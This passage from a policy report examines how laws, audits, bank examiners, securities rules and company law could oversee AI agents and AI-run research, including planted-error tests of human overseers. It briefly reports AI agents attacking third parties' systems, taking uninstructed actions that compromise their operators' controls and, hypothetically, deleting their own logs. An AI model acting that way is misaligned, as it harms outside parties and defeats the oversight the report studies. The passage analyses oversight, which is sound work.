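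A law could instead require a procedure, as the European and American oversight laws mostly do. The National Law Review proposes written rules on how a company monitors its agents, when it refers their activity to a person and who that person is, with stricter duties for more autonomous systems. An inspector can check all of this quickly. However, the participants in these experiments could already refuse a command or correct the code, and most of the time they didn't see a reason to.

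Planted errors test whether human supervisors would notice a real one, much as staged cases can test a company's automated monitors. In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers did this safely by changing only the text that testers saw, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

A legal test would need enough cases to estimate reliably how often an overseer catches errors. An overseer who catches eight errors out of ten might have a true catch rate from 49% to 94%, while for one who catches 80 out of 100 the range is 71% to 87%. The test must also count false alarms, or an overseer could score perfectly by rejecting everything. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could reuse to judge performance. A law should therefore hold the company responsible for the result and bar it from disciplining individuals for errors missed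 in the test.

It is too early for a statute to require people working alone to catch a high percentage of planted errors. Even the advanced programmers in Dissanayake's study missed 43% of the hidden defects, so a required rate of 90% would mainly encourage companies to plant obvious errors. Lawmakers could reasonably require basic procedures for every consequential agent and add planted-error tests for high-risk uses. The tests should cover the whole oversight process, including any AI screener, and the company should report the results to the regulator. If the catch rate fell below a level agreed in advance, the company would have to reduce what the agent may do without approval until the rate recovered.

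## Fit with existing compliance and audit regimes

Most organisations that face these duties already answer to other auditors and inspectors. Banks keep inventories of their models, software companies pay accounting firms to examine their security, and company directors must make sure that serious problems are reported to them. Much of the resulting evidence will also help them comply with the new rules. But the existing regimes were mostly designed for software that behaves the same way each time, and none of them covers how much AI research a company has handed over to AI.

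| Regime | What it checks | Who checks | Does it reach agents? | Does it reach automated AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | How an organisation manages AI risk | Nobody | Yes, in general terms | Only in general terms |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether a company has processes for managing AI | A private certification body | If the certificate's scope includes them | If the scope includes model development |
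| SOC 2 | Security and related controls of a service | An independent accounting firm | As part of a covered product | Not normally |
| US bank guidance | How a bank manages its models and their risks | Federal bank examiners | At banks the OCC supervises, since November 2026 | No |
| US securities supervision | Whether a firm supervises its business properly | FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator | Yes, when they do the firm's business | No |
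| EU conformity assessment | Whether a high-risk system meets the AI Act | Usually the provider itself | If their use is high-risk | No |

### The NIST framework

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions: govern (roles and policies), map (the system's context and risks), measure (testing) and manage (acting on the risks). An organisation that has followed it seriously will have a list of its AI systems, named people responsible for them, test results and a plan for incidents. As the National Law Review notes, the framework also lists the ability to shut a system down among practical safety measures, and advises that development of a system with unacceptable risk "should cease in a safe manner".

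This is useful evidence for an auditor, but the framework leaves each organisation to decide what risk is unacceptable. It also depends on a person making the important decisions. When an AI system does the research, it may make the most consequential choices about its successor.

NIST has begun to fill the gaps with separate documents on agents. On 16 October 2026 it published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the agencies' new term "control incident", which means an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The organisation's system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident it is the target. The agencies also define near misses, which most of the state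 incident rules leave out, and advise companies to start or resume a training run or evaluation only when their leaders are satisfied with the risk. OpenAI resumed its evaluations in July without knowing about the message board, and a formal decision of this kind might have prompted questions beforehand.

The definition excludes an agent that an attacker has hijacked, because the agencies treat its actions as instructed. A bank would need to record hijackings as well as the events the definition covers, since a customer can lose money in either case.

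Eleven days later NIST staff set out ten principles for identifying agents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that each agent should have its own identity that can be traced to whoever launched it, temporary and revocable access, and records it can't alter. This is close to what the Stop Rogue AI Act would order NIST to write, so NIST may do some of that work even if the bill fails. NIST accepts that present technology can't fully meet every principle. It also plans to update its guidance on incident response and logging, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

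NIST's main framework may change more slowly. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists revising it among the agency's tasks, but the stated purpose is to remove references to topics such as misinformation and diversity, which won't help people supervise AI agents. Taft's *AI In The Crosshairs* (2026) describes a version for financial firms, which a partnership backed by the US Treasury adapted from NIST's.

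### Certificates and security reports

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to control its AI work. Unlike the NIST framework, it leads to a certificate, which a private, accredited body issues after examining the company. Microsoft, for example, got its certificate for Azure AI Foundry Models from the firm Mastermind.

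Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates that cover model development as well as products, according to Bodkin and colleagues. The standard behind these certificates therefore covers the part of the company where automated research happens, which most regimes don't. But the certifier checks whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand the work. A company could always follow a sound procedure for approving changes to training while its researchers approve changes that agents wrote and nobody read.

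Anthropic already had its certificate when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a third party's machine during a test. The incident shows that a customer can infer little from the certificate about what a model will do. It isn't evidence that the certifier did a bad job, because the certificate was never a guarantee against such attacks.

SOC 2 is narrower and more familiar to business customers. An accounting firm reports on a service company's controls, such as who can reach customer data and how staff approve software changes. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. An AI auditor should want the Type 2 test because it relies on a sample of real events instead of written policies.

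Existing compliance regimes are limited by their scope. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated a week after the company admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, lists products such as ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding agent Codex. A bank can rely on the report for evidence of how OpenAI protects its data, but the list omits the internal systems on which OpenAI tests unreleased models, and the attack came from those systems.

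The company also chooses which of the five criteria the report covers. OpenAI chose four for its report for the first half of 2025: security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. It left out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and with proper authorisation. That criterion is probably the most relevant of the five for a customer who lets an agent issue refunds.

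### Bank examiners and agents

American banks have the longest experience of managing the risks of models. Since 2011 their regulators have expected them to document their models, monitor the results, and have the models checked by people who didn't build them. Three federal regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The new guidance therefore covers a formula that scores loan applicants, but not an agent that reads the score, asks the applicant for more documents and drafts the refusal.

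The new guidance is also less strict. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) points out that they can still criticise a bank when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The OCC filled much of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The framework's title refers to "super intelligence", which federal agencies now use to mean AI under an executive order from September. Most of the systems it covers are ordinary office agents. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* counts 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The framework creates no new requirements, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it.

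The main idea of the OCC's framework is that controls should grow with the harm an agent could do. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers, from tools that people control and that expose no customer data up to highly autonomous systems that can affect customers' money. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. Compute thresholds would rank these systems almost the other way round. Such thresholds make sense for a developer whose model might help build a weapon, but they would be useless in a bank.

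Examiners may also consider whether the people overseeing an agent have the information, authority and practical ability to step in. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with a model update or a new prompt. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) expects closer attention to agents that make payments, decide on credit in real time or release transactions held for suspected fraud.

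A framework without requirements can still influence banks because examiners have a right of entry and they come back. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that AI had become part of every bank examination, according to one source, and that examiners were asking about "kill switches". By October the three regulators wanted to know what limits banks place on agents, who approves the agents' actions and whether banks can trace the agents' decisions, sources said in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A manager who expects these questions will probably prepare more carefully than one with a strict legal duty that nobody inspects.

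The OCC's framework doesn't apply to state-chartered banks, which answer to other federal regulators. One of these, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, has asked for comments on how to change its technology examinations, including how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

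### Named supervisors at securities firms

Brokers' existing supervision rule covers whatever tools they use, so they don't need a special rule for agents. Rule 3110 from FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, requires each firm to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed and tailored to its business. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) confirms that the rule still applies when a firm uses generative AI. Firms must also name the people responsible for supervision, so someone should always be accountable for an agent that trades or writes to customers.

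The same report warns that agents may exceed their authority and that long chains of reasoning are hard to audit. It suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the loop and how to track and restrict an agent's actions. For generative AI in general, it suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. These are suggestions, but Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* argues that a firm's obligations change materially once a system can act, because rules on supervision, testing of supervisory controls and record-keeping then all apply. Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the firm stays responsible however independent the agent is.

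This is probably the best existing model for deployers. It has worked for trading algorithms without any definition of intelligence or autonomy. But how well supervisors can do their job is limited by the evidence they see. FINRA found that firms mostly use generative AI to summarise documents, so few supervisors have much practice with agents that act.

### The EU lets most providers check themselves

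The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before anyone may sell or use a high-risk AI system in the EU. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and staff evaluation, Article 43 leaves the assessment to the provider. The provider examines its own quality management system and technical documents, signs a declaration that the system complies and applies the CE mark. No outsider has to review the documents before the system is sold or used, though authorities can demand them later.

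The EU procedure doesn't subject most office agents to independent review. Accredited outside bodies assess some biometric systems, and AI inside products such as medical devices generally goes through any outside check the product already needs.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The Act exempts changes to a system that keeps learning if the provider described them in advance and included them in the first assessment. This suits a fraud detector that adjusts its thresholds every week. A system that rewrites its own code would be hard to fit within the exception, because the provider would have to predict the changes well enough to document them.

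Companies can reuse much of their existing compliance work. For example, the records behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will help a provider show that it has a quality management system. But the certificate can't replace the assessment, because the Act presumes compliance only for systems that follow European standards adopted for the purpose.

### The comparison with company accounts

Supporters of AI audits often compare them with financial audits of companies. The US Congress overhauled financial auditing with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, whose auditors had approved their accounts. Three of the Act's reforms are most relevant to AI audits.

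**Independence.** An accounting firm can't sell an audit client certain other services, such as bookkeeping or designing its financial systems. The partner in charge must hand the audit over to another partner after five years. A committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires the auditor. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year. Illinois has no rule on rotation, and California removed its limit on auditors joining the companies they audit.

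The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers auditors of listed companies, sets their standards, inspects samples of their work and can punish them. Levies on companies and brokers pay for it. California's agency will be able to suspend a verification organisation, but the laws don't require anyone to reopen a finished AI audit to check whether the auditor had enough evidence.

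A public company's chief executive and chief financial officer must each certify every annual and quarterly report, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. In Illinois, the lead auditor will sign the AI audit, but the audit rules don't require the developer's chief executive to sign anything.

The comparison with accounting audits holds for incentives, because in both cases managers know far more than outsiders, gain from looking good and choose what to show. It also holds for internal controls. An accounting auditor checks whether two people had to approve a large payment, and an AI auditor can check in much the same way whether an alarm about an agent reached someone who could stop the agent. The National Law Review describes the four layers of the White House accord as having the same design.

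The comparison with financial audit fails when the auditor has to judge the result. Two accountants with the same invoices should arrive at roughly the same revenue, because settled rules determine when a sale counts. An auditor can also ask a bank to confirm that an account holds $40 million. No one outside a developer can confirm that a model has no hidden abilities, and two good evaluators may disagree about whether it is dangerous. Accounts also mostly describe the past year, while a safety claim concerns what a model will do next. Bodkin and colleagues similarly point out that existing laws certify people's knowledge of accounts, medicines or nuclear plants, whose principles experts understand much better than they understand AI.

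A chief executive therefore can't honestly certify that a model is safe, but could certify that the company ran its promised tests before wide internal use, that it told the auditor about every known incident, and that no one overruled the safety officer without giving a written reason. To sign that without fear, the chief executive would have to make subordinates produce the evidence.

The lack of settled standards is a weaker reason to wait than it seems. In the 1930s, American law began requiring companies that sold shares to the public to have their accounts audited. The present standard-setter, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, opened in 1973, and accountants developed many of the rules while doing the audits. With AI, there may be less time to develop rules this way, and a bad early audit could do more damage.

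### What directors have to know

Company law may already require boards to watch over self-improving systems. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* makes this argument for companies incorporated in Delaware, which include almost all those close to RSI. It counts a deployment as recursive self-improvement only if it meets three conditions:

- the system makes lasting changes to the mechanisms that produce its intelligence;
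- its ability to change itself compounds from one round to the next;
- people have only limited control over the loop.

The article holds that companies are already deploying such systems, including outside the AI industry, and gives the example of a logistics company whose routing agent rewrites its own scheduling code overnight. The example is doubtful because writing better schedules doesn't make an agent better at rewriting code, so the agent could run for years without meeting the second condition. Anthropic's research comes closer, but in August a person still approved the work that Claude led, and a court would have to decide whether approval without much understanding counts as control. The article's practical question for directors is better than its example: can the system alter its own code or training without a person reviewing each material change, and could the company reconstruct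 those changes from its logs?

The legal duty comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case. Directors can be personally liable if they make no real effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to the board, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Later cases made the duty stricter for risks critical to the business, such as food safety at an ice-cream maker in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). A 2023 case involving McDonald's extended a similar duty to senior officers within their own areas, so a chief technology officer who learned that an agent was deleting its logs and told no one could breach this duty.

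Shareholders would find such a case hard to win because they must show bad faith, not just carelessness. When hackers used SolarWinds' software to get into thousands of its customers' networks, shareholders sued the directors for poor oversight, but the courts dismissed the claim because the shareholders hadn't shown bad faith. A board whose AI agents attacked another company would make the same defence. According to the article, the claim would be strongest if the record showed that directors had been told a design would make the system impossible to monitor and went ahead anyway. No one has yet brought a case over RSI.

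Mandatory audits could change this. Once a board has read an Illinois audit that finds a material deviation, its directors can no longer say they didn't know about it. If they do nothing and an accident follows, the report becomes evidence that they ignored a warning. The accord's board committees would create the same kind of record. Such records give directors a reason to act on a bad report, but they also give managers a reason to want a vague one.

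The article advises boards to ask for a single, regularly updated file on self-improving systems that covers their design, logs, human approvals, incident plans and reports under SB 53. This file would contain most of what an Illinois auditor needs.

### What two organisations already hold

Suppose a large frontier developer sells its models worldwide, and a US national bank rents an agent to make payments and help decide personal loan applications in Colorado and France. Both companies have well-run compliance departments.

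| Organisation | New duty or expectation | Evidence it already holds | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publish and follow a safety framework (California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028) | ISO/IEC 42001 policies, roles and internal audits | Whether its danger thresholds and tests are any good |
| Developer | Manage catastrophic risk from internal use (same laws) | Access records and software change logs | Records of what research agents did, and whether anyone understood it |
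| Developer | Report critical safety incidents (same states) | A security team and a breach procedure | Detecting harm that its own agents cause to others |
| Developer | Annual outside audit (Illinois, from 2028) | SOC 2 and ISO audit files | An auditor who knows frontier safety and can see research systems |
| Developer | Report compute used for AI-run research (California recommendation) | Compute and billing logs | An agreed definition and an outside check |
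| Bank | Human review after a refused loan (Colorado, from 2027) | Loan files and a complaints process | Reviewers who look at the original evidence and can overrule the agent |
| Bank | Trained overseers and six months of logs (EU, from December 2027) | Named managers and transaction records | The agent's intermediate steps, which the vendor may hold |
| Bank | Know, limit and suspend its agents (OCC examiners' framework) | A model inventory, vendor files and continuity plans | Agents that vendors add to existing software; a tested stop for half-finished payments |

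The developer's certificates cover its management and products best and its research least, so it will have to create new evidence about its research. The bank's main difficulty is access to information. It knows how to document a decision and challenge a model, but its vendor knows why the agent acted, and the vendor's supplier may know more.

Neither organisation's existing evidence shows how often its overseers catch mistakes. A SOC 2 auditor can confirm that a manager approved 500 changes, but only a test such as planting an error can show whether the manager would have refused a bad one.

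### Could one audit serve several laws?

The three state laws are so similar that a developer can write one framework that meets the strictest wording in each. A company that meets the shortest deadline for incident reports also meets the others, though it will still have to send a separate report to each office.

Audits are harder to combine, because the Illinois auditor checks the developer's promises and the accord's auditor checks the developer's controls. A sensible developer would order one investigation, in which the audit team collects the logs, interviews staff and tests the controls once, then writes a separate report with the conclusions each scheme requires. The team could also use SOC 2 test results for ordinary security controls and spend its own time on the research agents.

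The team would have to satisfy the strictest independence rule that applied to any part of the work. From 2029, if the work included a covered audit under California law, the state's 12-month rule could exclude former employees of the developer whom Illinois would accept. Sharing also means that one firm's mistake is repeated in every report that relies on its work.

According to the law firm Akerman, a company that relies on the Illinois clause on equivalent federal rules and then breaks the federal standard also breaks Illinois law, so the state's attorney general could enforce federal rules that the federal government had chosen not to enforce. Going by Akerman's analysis, the clause covers only federal standards, so an audit for another state would have to meet the Illinois requirements in full.

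### Contracts carry the duties to smaller firms

Akerman expects the Illinois law to cover perhaps a dozen companies. Many more will face similar demands in their contracts, because a bank that must explain an agent to examiners will ask its vendor for the explanation. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) names AI vendors, systems integrators, fintech companies and lending partners among those who should expect this.

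The firm recommends that contracts state exactly what an agent may do. A customer service agent might answer questions about accounts and book appointments, but not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability for a claim. The contract would also set the threshold at which the agent must stop and ask a person, and require approval for any expansion of its access. The National Law Review adds audit rights, notice of incidents and model changes, limits on using customer data for training, and a division of liability.

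These terms could do more for daily oversight than many statutes because they describe a particular agent, but a small vendor may be unable to keep them. Suppose a company with 20 employees builds a customer service agent on a frontier developer's model and sells it to 40 banks. Each bank wants notice of every change to the underlying model and access to the records after an incident. The vendor can promise this only if the developer has promised it to the vendor, and a company that small has little power to negotiate with the developer.

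It also has to answer 40 sets of questions, which at 15 hours each takes 600 hours a year, about a third of one employee's time. SOC 2 reports became popular largely because they let a vendor answer many customers with one document. A common report on agents, covering permissions, logs, stops and incidents, could do the same. The OCC's 16 components would be a reasonable first draft of its contents.

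### What all this costs

No developer has gone through an Illinois audit, so the price is unknown. A rough calculation suggests the auditors' time won't be the main expense. Ten people working for 12 weeks (60 working days) at $3,000 a day each would cost $1.8 million. That is about 0.4% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

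Deeper reviews could cost much more because AI has to read the agents' records. At $1 per million tokens, the 400 million tokens a minute that METR wants for its assessments would cost $576,000 a day and exceed the whole $1.8 million in just over three days. A developer pays less than the list price for its own model, and reviewers wouldn't need full capacity all the time. Still, guaranteeing auditors access to records may be of little use if the law doesn't also guarantee them the compute to read those records.

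For deployers, most of the cost is monitoring and staff. The Stanford article cites a NIST report which found that thorough monitoring is expensive, logs are often scattered across systems, and qualified people are hard to find. The article concludes that a company that skips monitoring is often making a rational economic choice. This is a good argument for a legal duty to monitor, since without one a careful company pays for monitoring while its competitor does not.

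Sarbanes–Oxley requires an outside auditor to vouch for a company's financial controls. This proved so costly for small listed companies that Congress permanently exempted many of them in 2010. AI laws with high revenue thresholds spare small developers a similar cost, but contracts can still require independent review of companies of any size.

### The paperwork objection

Critics expect these requirements to produce paperwork without improving safety. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that opposed the Illinois bill, warned of "process for process's sake". It wanted Illinois to follow Virginia and Connecticut, which told state agencies to study independent verification before requiring it. Another industry group, TechNet, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards.

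People who know an auditor will check for a signature learn to produce one, whether or not they have done the work it certifies. Safety staff also spend more of their time explaining their work to outsiders as their company answers to more regimes. A certificate can also reassure customers who would otherwise have asked harder questions.

But documents become useful when someone tests them against events. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), a Delaware court refused to accept the outward signs of oversight as a defence. The company had an audit committee but had failed for years to deal with problems that its auditors reported. The OCC's framework applies a similar standard to agents. It suggests that a bank describe an agent's limits in testable terms, and it lets examiners treat activity outside those limits, such as waiving a fee without permission, as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable.

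An auditor can apply this by starting with the actions and working back to the paperwork. They might pick 50 actions a bank's AI agents took last month and ask the bank to show, for each one, who authorised it, what information the agent used and who could have stopped it. If the bank can answer for only 35, its manuals are wrong or its staff aren't following them, and the auditor has 15 specific cases to investigate.
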